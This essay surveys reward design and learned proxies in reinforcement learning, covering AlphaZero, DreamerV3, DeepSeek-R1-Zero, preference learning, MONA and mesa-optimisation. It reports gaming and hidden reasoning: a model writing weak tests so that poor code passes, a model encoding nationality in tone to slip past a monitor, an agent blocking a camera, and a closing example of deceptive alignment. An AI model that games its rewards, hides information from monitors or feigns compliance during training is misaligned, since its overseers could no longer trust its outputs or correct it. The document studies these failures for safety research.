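Silver and colleagues rated the network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The program therefore avoids hand-supplied proxies by combining many learned judgements with heavy computation at every move.

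With enough self-play, the learned value estimate can approximate the ideal potential that Ng and colleagues described. As long as the estimate is wrong, the search may steer towards positions that look good but aren't. But the program gets no reward for reaching them, and the results of its games keep correcting the estimate.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder case because the agent sees only part of a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, then find and smelt iron for a third. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their algorithm DreamerV3 was the first to learn from scratch to collect diamonds without human demonstrations or a curriculum.

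DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own experience. The model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The agent then practises on short sequences that the model generates, which takes much less computation than playing the game. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. The other learning algorithms they tried got no further than the iron pickaxe.

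The researchers followed a Minecraft competition that rewards twelve milestones: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. The eleven rewards before the diamond are hand-supplied step bonuses that together give the sequence of steps to reach it. The agent still had to discover how to obtain each item and how many of each the next step required.

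These bonuses are fairly safe by the standards of the shaping literature. The agent can't collect them repeatedly, because each is available only once per episode, and the items lie on the way to the diamond. The agent also lost 0.01 reward for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered. These losses and gains cancel apart from discounting, so this comes close to potential-based shaping with health as the score. DreamerV3 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn a long task without demonstrations, but it doesn't show that an agent could find a diamond if it were rewarded only for the diamond.

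### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Outside games, language model training comes closer to outcome-only reward. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as adding one token (a word or part of a word). The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete. They credit DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with popularising rewards that a program can verify.

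DeepSeek's 2025 report on that model also describes an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with a base model trained to predict text, skipped the usual training on worked solutions, and gave the model problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. A rule compared each mathematical answer with the known one, and a compiler ran each program on test cases. The company also kept a small bonus for format, which rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

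The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. It compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers are right and score 1 while twelve are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. No one has to judge individual lines of reasoning, and no value network estimates progress partway through a solution.

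On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent (77.9 per cent in the *Nature* version of the report). Taking the most common of 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model's solutions also grew much longer during training, and it began to check and revise them, although no reward was specified for either.

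DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because the model being trained might exploit their errors during large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra computation and complicate the process. It also objected to rewarding individual steps because, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and harder to decide whether one is correct. It added that automatic labels may not be good enough and that human labelling is too slow to scale up. Research surveyed by Yang and colleagues gives some support to the concern about automatic labels. One group found that estimating a step's quality from the success of its continuations often produced worse labels than human annotators did.

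DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style tree search but could not make it work well. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, most of them illegal in any one position, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every step. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value network that could guide the search. For language, it kept only the final check, without the self-play and search that had replaced human guidance in Go.

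### Removed or moved?

People still supplied a good deal to each of these systems.

| System | Rules or simulator | Reward before the final result | Human examples | Choice of tasks and other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules of Go, which the search uses | None | None | One game; board symmetries; a network suited to a grid |
| AlphaZero | Exact rules of each game | None | None | Three two-player games; a network suited to a grid; a limit on game length |
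| DreamerV3 | The Minecraft program, as a place to act | Eleven milestones and small rewards for health | None | A competition task; ready-made crafting actions; faster block breaking |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer checker, compiler and test cases | None for reasoning steps; a reward for format | Trillions of tokens of pretraining text | Problems with checkable answers; a prompt that asks for reasoning first |

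One way to check whether a shortcut is gone is to ask what the agent would do without the help that remains. When DeepMind stopped training its Go program on human games, the program became stronger. It still had the rules, but these are part of the task and don't favour any style of play. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of each game instead of searching with the rules, and played about as well as AlphaZero. In board games, then, the shortcuts seem to be gone.

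In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's case, the shortcuts have mostly moved into the pretraining text, which contains a vast number of worked solutions that serve as demonstrations. An untrained network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Because the base model had learned from human writing, it could already solve about one competition problem in six before reinforcement learning began. *Reward is enough* treats learning from human data as insufficient for general intelligence, because such data mostly covers problems that people have already solved. DeepSeek's result suggests that learning from human data can still be an extremely useful starting point.

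Moving a shortcut from the reward to the pretraining text can be worthwhile. A step bonus rewards the agent for the step throughout training, whereas pretraining text only affects where the agent starts, and later rewards can override it. They may not, however, because two habits learned from the text may earn the same reward, as going to doors and going to red things did in the maze.

DeepSeek also put some shortcuts back, because it wanted more than correct answers and had no simple rule for the rest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote reasoning that people found hard to read, since its reward measured neither problem. To make the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of example solutions, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning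 stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### What the approach needs

Training on outcomes alone requires a quick test of success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A person who spent one minute checking each answer would need ten years without a break.

The test also has to be exact, because nothing else in the reward corrects its mistakes. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a compiler only establishes that a program passes the chosen test cases, and a program can pass them without solving the problem. Many ordinary tasks have no test that is both exact and easy to run. For example, *Reward is enough* describes a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, and suggests measuring cleanliness through occasional inspection by a person.

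Finally, the agent needs some chance of succeeding before it has learned anything from the reward. If a model solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that chance is 1.6 per cent. When all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the reward. Self-play avoids this problem in Go, but it isn't available to an untrained agent that has to reach Ascension in NetHack.

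## The view that the objective should be learned from people

An outcome-only reward needs an exact test of success, and nobody has one for much of what people want, such as a helpful answer. Some researchers conclude that designers shouldn't treat any reward they write as final. They think the agent should infer the objective, which exists only in people's heads, using demonstrations, comparisons between attempts and even the written reward as evidence. This is difficult because people's choices reflect both what they want and their beliefs about how to get it.

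### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to drive to a pot of gold. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward favours short routes that stay off the grass. She never thought of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

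The robot can do better if it knows where Alice tested her reward. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on her lava-free maps, so leaving the penalty out isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The method therefore assumes only that designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour that scores well on their true objective in the environment they had in mind.

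Let φ be a list of a route's features, such as its number of steps on dirt, grass and lava, and let w be a list of weights, so that the reward for the route is w·φ. For each reward d that Alice could have written, φ_d is the average list of features for a robot that follows d on her training maps. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes d is proportional to

exp(b w·φ_d)

where b is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights after it has seen the reward she wrote:

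P(w | d) ∝ P(w) × exp(b w·φ_d) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief about w, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(b w·φ_d′) over every reward d′ she might have written instead. Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring weights just because they rate every route highly.

On Alice's maps, the lava entry of φ is zero for every route, so the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. If the robot began by treating the weights as independent, it remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The weight on grass does affect the fraction, so the robot can learn about it. If Alice's reward kept the robot off grass that it could have crossed, she probably dislikes driving on grass.

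Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up a random sample of rewards. The other computes how the robot would drive under Alice's reward on the training maps, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it b times, and infers her weights from those demonstrations.

The same reasoning could make a step bonus less dangerous. If a designer rewards the robot for picking up keys, and in training the robot picks up one key and leaves, a true objective of only leaving explains the reward design about as well as one that also includes collecting keys. The robot then has no good reason to collect keys for their own sake in a new building.

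### Cautious planning on unfamiliar ground

A robot that maximised its average reward over all the possible weights would act as if it had a single, averaged reward, so its uncertainty would make no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample weights from its belief and choose the route that does best under the least favourable ones. Suppose a shortcut across one cell of lava saves 1 point of travel cost, and the sampled weights for lava are 5, 0 and −5. The average is 0, so a robot that uses the average takes the shortcut. With a weight of −5 the shortcut loses 4 points overall, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round.

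The tests used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot crossed lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In a second test, the robot had two sensors whose terrain readings matched throughout training. On the new maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, much as doors and redness no longer went together in the maze. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

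In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label. The simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells, and the robot still avoided lava. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known types and then based the reward on its output, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

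These tests are small and didn't ask real engineers to write rewards, and the method assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to consult its designer.

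### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For most tasks, nobody can list the relevant features, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player. An annotator then watched pairs of clips from the agent's play, with each clip lasting 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds), and chose the better one or called them equal.

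The reward model takes in the screen and predicts a reward for each step. To fit it, the researchers assumed that the annotator prefers the first clip with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. If R₁ is higher by 1, the model predicts that the annotator will choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Elo ratings work in much the same way, with the clips as players. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, while the agent learns from the predicted rewards and produces new clips to compare.

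The method makes good use of people's time. The longest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience and would take a person about nine hours at an assumed rate of 750 an hour. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the game's score replaced the human annotator. Agents trained with both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed agents trained only to imitate in most of the games, and exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro.

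Human annotators did better than the program in only one game, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random slips explain part of the gap, since the annotators mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the pairs. But their preferences also differed from the game score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped it in repetitive behaviour instead of helping it explore.

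The annotators had instructions to judge only what they could see happen. This is hard with a 1.7-second clip, which seldom shows the result that matters, so a person tends to judge where the play is heading. Everyday choices are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference will cook more vegetables even for the person who dislikes them, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

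### When means look like ends

This example comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, who studied how much harm the confusion can do. The true reward r of a state is what a person wants from the state itself. Its value V also counts what it is expected to lead to. More exactly, V is the total amount by which rewards from that state onwards exceed the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

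c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the proxy reward for each state is that state's value. The constants c and k are included because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount to every state doesn't change which policy is best.

The test case has three states. The agent waits in a common state where the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state where the reward is −1 per step and it can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, collects a large reward M and returns to the common state. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01, M = 1,000 and β = 0.1, with values measured from the common state.

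| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

The proxy reward is still about ten times as large at the goal as at the intermediate state. But an agent that keeps returning to the goal spends about 98 per cent of its time waiting, so it averages only 10.7 per step on the proxy, compared with 97 if it stays in the intermediate state forever. The true reward averages 9.8 per step under the first policy and −1, the worst possible result, under the second. With these numbers, any β above about 0.011 makes the agent stay in the intermediate state.

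For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy is the worst policy under the true reward once M is large enough and ε is small enough. In an extended version of the same paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient.

Such a small error is so harmful in this environment because the agent can't return often to the states with high reward, but can return often to states with high value and reward well below the average. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but they leave a general proof to later work and concede that their exact definition of conflation probably won't fit real reward models.

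They also show how fitting a reward model can produce the confusion. Suppose a person compares two steps from the same starting state, one leading to state A and the other to state B, and chooses according to reward so far plus expected future reward. The starting state counts equally on both sides, so the choice depends only on V(A) − V(B). The standard method assumes the choice depends on r̂(A) − r̂(B) instead. With unlimited data that links all the states, r̂ therefore equals V plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

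### A key and a door

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it opens a door, which is ten steps past a key. An annotator likes to see the agent at the key, so the reward model gives it 0.02 for every step it stands there. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing at the key forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. Walking to the door is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, so the agent stays at the key. Any misplaced reward above about 0.009 per step would have the same effect.

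The result depends on the door giving a reward only once. If the agent could return to the key and reopen the door every 20 steps, the door would be worth about 5 and the agent would leave.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes in value. The key's true value is about 0.904, so an agent that stood still there would receive 0.99 × 0.904 − 0.904, or about −0.009 per step. True value, which Ng and colleagues described as the ideal potential, causes the problem here when a reward model's output gives it in full at every step.

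### The ladder and the window

Two of the Atari agents behaved much like this. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, and Hero, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. From the videos, Marklund and colleagues describe the Montezuma's Revenge agent as climbing a ladder on the way to the key and then staying on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

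The two agents fit the theory's description of the environment, since an agent can stand on a ladder indefinitely but can't keep collecting the same prize. They are weaker evidence that human foresight caused the problem, because the frozen models appear to have learned from a program that compared clips by score and had no beliefs about what a ladder leads to. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A comparison shows which clip contained more reward but not at which step the reward arrived, so the model can assign reward to the steps just before it. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge and the dropped balls in Pong are better examples of people rewarding a means, since both came from human labels.

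Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when annotators kept comparing new clips during training. Once an agent had spent a while on the ladder, clips of it there came up for comparison, and the annotator could mark them down. This is a good defence as long as the annotator can recognise the fault.

### Judging one step at a time

Defenders of learning from people can also reply that the annotators were right to think about the future. They correctly judged the long-run value of being at the key, which helps the agent reach the door. The mistake was to use this judgement as a reward for an agent that adds up its rewards over time. The key's value comes from the door, so an agent that collects it at every step counts the door's value repeatedly.

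An agent can't make this mistake if it looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value. At the key, a step towards the door leads to a state with a value of about 0.914, compared with 0.904 for standing still. The agent takes the step, and the same comparison keeps it moving until it opens the door. An ordinary agent that received those same values as rewards would stay put, because its rewards would total about 90 for standing still and about 9 for walking to the door.

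*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this principle, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is the scheme with two rewards per step that David Lindner discussed on AXRP. The second reward, called approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training adjusts each action to maximise the sum of that step's two rewards and ignores all later rewards.

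If the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, the agent is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results follow from standard theory, but they assume approval far more accurate than people could give. On the track to the door, the overseer would have to notice a difference of about 1 per cent between stepping forwards and standing still.

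The main appeal of Farquhar and colleagues' method is safety. It is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action that looks harmless sets up a later reward. Ordinary training reinforces the early action because the reward follows it. Their method does not credit the early action with that later reward, so training never reinforces the set-up, even if no overseer would have spotted it.

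In two of their experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash completed two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the second reward influence the first step. In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that a poor program could pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The experimenters had told both models to behave like bad programmers at the outset, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

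The second task concerned loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The experimenters designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it dwelt on the lack of spare income. A monitor that penalised references to nationality rarely flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it.

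The experimenters think the first model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and did not learn to be secretive from the monitor's penalty. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information.

In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that used one of the two blocks to obstruct the camera could earn the reward for both. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single block, as intended, while agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. But when the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The horizon then had to be long enough to compensate for the noise but too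 short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

### What one-step training costs

An overseer who approves only of actions that seem useful will reject a strong move that looks like a mistake. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players, who understood its strength only afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. That would be a loss with no benefit in Go, because the reward is exact. But when the reward may be wrong, a plan the overseer can't understand could be either a discovery or a reward hack, and MONA sacrifices such discoveries to avoid the hacks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

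The overseer also can't base approval on how an action turns out. In the loan task, the experimenters tried basing it on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The hidden signals returned because the frozen model also responded to tone. The overseer has to approve actions by predicting whether they will help, which again limits the agent to plans that somebody can follow.

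MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks. A chatbot that flatters its user gets its reward immediately, and the programming model could still have written code that just returned the answers needed to pass its tests. Designers therefore have to choose steps short enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

Learning from people also changes who has to supply the subgoals. Nobody has to write down that keys open doors, but the overseer has to recognise it whenever a key comes up, and the agent has to learn enough of these judgements to act on them one step at a time. The agent's objective covers only one step, but knowledge of which steps are useful reaches the trained network through the overseer's approval. Training gives the network no incentive to plan several steps ahead, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might still do so in pursuit of goals it acquired in some other way.

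## The view that learners form proxies whatever the reward

Some researchers doubt that designers can keep proxies out by reshaping a bonus, removing it, or replacing it with human judgement. An agent with limited time, memory and computing power often does better if it pursues intermediate goals for their own sake, so training that selects for performance will tend to produce agents that do. If this is right, agents trained without hand-supplied shortcuts will still form proxies, but nobody will have chosen which ones.

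### Better rewards for limited agents

"Should the artificial agent's goals be the same as the agent designer's goals?" Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, remark that researchers seldom ask this question. They answer that a limited agent should often have different goals. In their framework, the designer has a measure of success F, such as the number of worms a simulated bird eats in its lifetime. The agent learns from a reward r, which need not match F. The best reward is

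r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from r, and E averages over the environments it might face. Rewarding success directly is one of the options, so by definition the best reward can't do worse than that. Experiments have to show whether another reward does better.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same cell. It learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it at every step, but the model uses only what the bird observes at that moment, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked.

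| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Worms only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
| Worms, plus a larger reward for actions the bird hasn't taken recently | 408.7 |

With worms as its only reward, the bird did far worse than chance. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, and the bird failed to search. The best reward the experimenters found gives 0.147 for a worm and 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, while returning to it after ten steps earns 90 per cent of the maximum, so the bird keeps exploring the corridors all its life. The designer cares only about worms, so this exploration reward, which is worth more to the bird than food, is a proxy.

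The proxy makes up for the bird's poor memory. Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent in the same world that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. In runs of 200,000 steps, it ate about 11.5 worms per 100 steps, compared with 7.5 for the bird with the exploration reward. In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The exploration reward helped most at intermediate depths, sometimes helping as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward did better than one for eating worms alone.

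Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a separate reward. Their results come from a world with only nine cells, but they suggest that an agent with enough memory and foresight can do without proxies.

A useful proxy may also need careful weighting. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an agent scores a point for each step it isn't hungry. Drinking earns nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent was rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

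Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and given the bird's faulty model, the best policy for the worm reward gets stuck. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about an agent whose food, hidden in boxes, appears only in the second half of its life. The best reward encourages the agent to open boxes from the start, so that it already knows how when the food arrives. A shaping bonus for opening boxes could fade before then. Shaping is safe because its influence fades as the agent learns, but for the same reason it cannot compensate for a permanent weakness.

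In all these experiments, people set up the search for a good reward, trying 54,000 rewards in the boxes experiment. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the early results "weak mitigation" of an agent's limits because they show only that better rewards exist. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, went on to adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, but they still built in the procedure for improving it. Ordinary training only adjusts a network's parameters, so a further argument is needed to show that it also produces proxies.

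### Proxies as computation done in advance

Hubinger and colleagues give such an argument for learned optimisers. A network that pursued the true objective directly would have to work out, as it acted, how everything it encountered affected that objective. Training can do this computation in advance and store the result as proxy goals that usually serve the true objective.

In the corridor, the bonus for the key replaced one long search with two short ones, but only during training. A planner with its own goal of reaching the key does two short searches instead of one long one every time it plans.

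Their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes, yet people mostly care about things like food, company, mating and avoiding pain. These goals are fairly easy to pursue directly, and among our ancestors they were correlated with survival and reproduction. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by aiming directly at having descendants, but that for anyone else it helps to value eating and sex in themselves.

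The saving depends on a fairly stable relationship between the proxy and the objective. But even an imperfect proxy can be worthwhile if it frees enough computation for better planning. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where there is more to work out and there are more proxies available. A penalty on slow computation could make this worse. It would discourage networks from learning to search at all, but any network that did search would have more reason to rely on proxies. (They also argue that proxies can be shorter to specify than the true objective, which is a separate claim.)

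They offer evolution as an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Early humans had no way to observe genes, for example, whereas a trained network may receive plenty of information about its objective.

It is also unclear how many human goals evolution installed. The forum post *two notions of a goal* claims that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. Singh and colleagues think curiosity, at least, is innate. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Animals also keep exploring when it brings no other reward, whereas something they have learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it. If most human goals are nevertheless learned, they are better evidence of how a single learner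 acquires proxies than of what selection over generations produces.

### Why proxies might come first

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, makes many small changes to the network's parameters. Each change has to improve performance given the current state of the rest of the network. If an agent needs keys to get through locked doors to an exit, a component that helps it get keys is useful almost immediately. A component that represents how keys lead to the exit is useful only once the agent can get keys, so it tends to develop later.

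Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a learned optimiser might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only then, possibly, start to pursue the real objective. They call this argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into parts.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis developed a more detailed version. He observes that a network builds its world model gradually, because complex concepts depend on simpler ones. A rule of thumb can only use concepts the network already has, and early in training these might include redness but not exits. Gradient descent makes only changes that improve performance immediately, so it attaches rules to whatever available concepts correlate with the objective, even though it would be better to wait until the network has a concept of an exit and attach behaviour to that.

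By the time the network has a concept of an exit, its existing rules may already lead it to the exit in most cases. Rebuilding its behaviour around the new concept would improve performance only slightly, so the gradient towards doing so is weak. Ruthenis connects this to gradient starvation, in which the features a network has already learned weaken the gradient for learning others.

Ruthenis expects general-purpose search to appear late in training, since it is useful only with a good world model. By then the network would have many rules that work well but no behaviour aimed at the objective itself. Training would therefore use the new search to make the old rules more effective, and some of them would gradually turn into goals. After that, training could improve the network by correcting its goals or by strengthening its search. Ruthenis thinks strengthening the search would usually help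 more, because correcting a messy set of goals takes many small changes. Training would correct the goals mainly when the search became strong enough for their flaws to hurt performance.

### What gradient starvation shows

A simple classifier is enough to produce gradient starvation. Suppose it has to recognise doors from two features, colour and shape, which agree on every training example. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a high score means "door", and the standard loss for a door is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each training step then increases weight wᵢ in proportion to

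xᵢ / (1 + eˢ)

Let the colour signal x₁ be 5 and the shape signal x₂ be 1, with both weights starting at zero. The colour weight grows five times as fast and multiplies a signal five times as large, so colour contributes 25 times as much to the score. When the score reaches 5, about 4.8 comes from colour and 0.2 from shape. By then 1/(1 + eˢ) has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, and both weights are growing about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The classifier has almost stopped learning about shape because colour already produces the right answers. If colour later indicates the wrong class, the score is about −4.6, and the classifier chooses that class with high confidence.

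Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks in work first released in 2020. In one experiment, a network had to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that fitted their shape. When the experimenters moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, it relied almost entirely on the points' horizontal position.

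They also trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the correct label. When the test mostly reversed the relationship between colour and label, an ordinary network did worse than chance. Adding a penalty for large output scores restored much of the lost accuracy. This suggests that designers can reduce starvation by changing the loss, without knowing in advance which feature the network will neglect.

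These results support one step of Ruthenis's argument, that early success with an easy feature can leave little pressure to learn a better one. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's method, for example, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. If a model reliably gets the right answers by using a proxy, the reward creates no pressure for it to change.

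However, the experiments used classifiers that had access to both features from the start. They don't show that a concept acquired late won't influence behaviour, and they don't involve goals or planning. The rest of the argument remains conjecture: that general search appears late, that training makes it serve existing rules, and that strengthening it is easier than correcting the goals. Ruthenis himself leaves open how much the goals would change once search appeared.

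Language models also fit his timeline poorly. They learn much about the world from text before they receive any reward, so they may already have the relevant concept when reinforcement learning begins. Ruthenis proposed a similar order as a remedy, with the world model first and the goal last. Critics replied that a network with a rich world model could express many goals in simple terms, including "make the reward number as large as possible", and that several of these goals would earn the same reward.

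### A danger that grows with capability

Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors. It cleans well until it has a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot values having dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Both robots were trained with a correct reward, but each learned a proxy that works only as long as cleaning is the best way to satisfy it. A more capable robot is more likely to find a better way to satisfy its proxy.

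They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a network works out what its training rewards and complies only to keep its own goal from being changed. Their example is an agent that wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while its training rewards reaching corner A. It will play five episodes, and training can change it only after the first two. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this can therefore reach its own goal more often by going to A during training.

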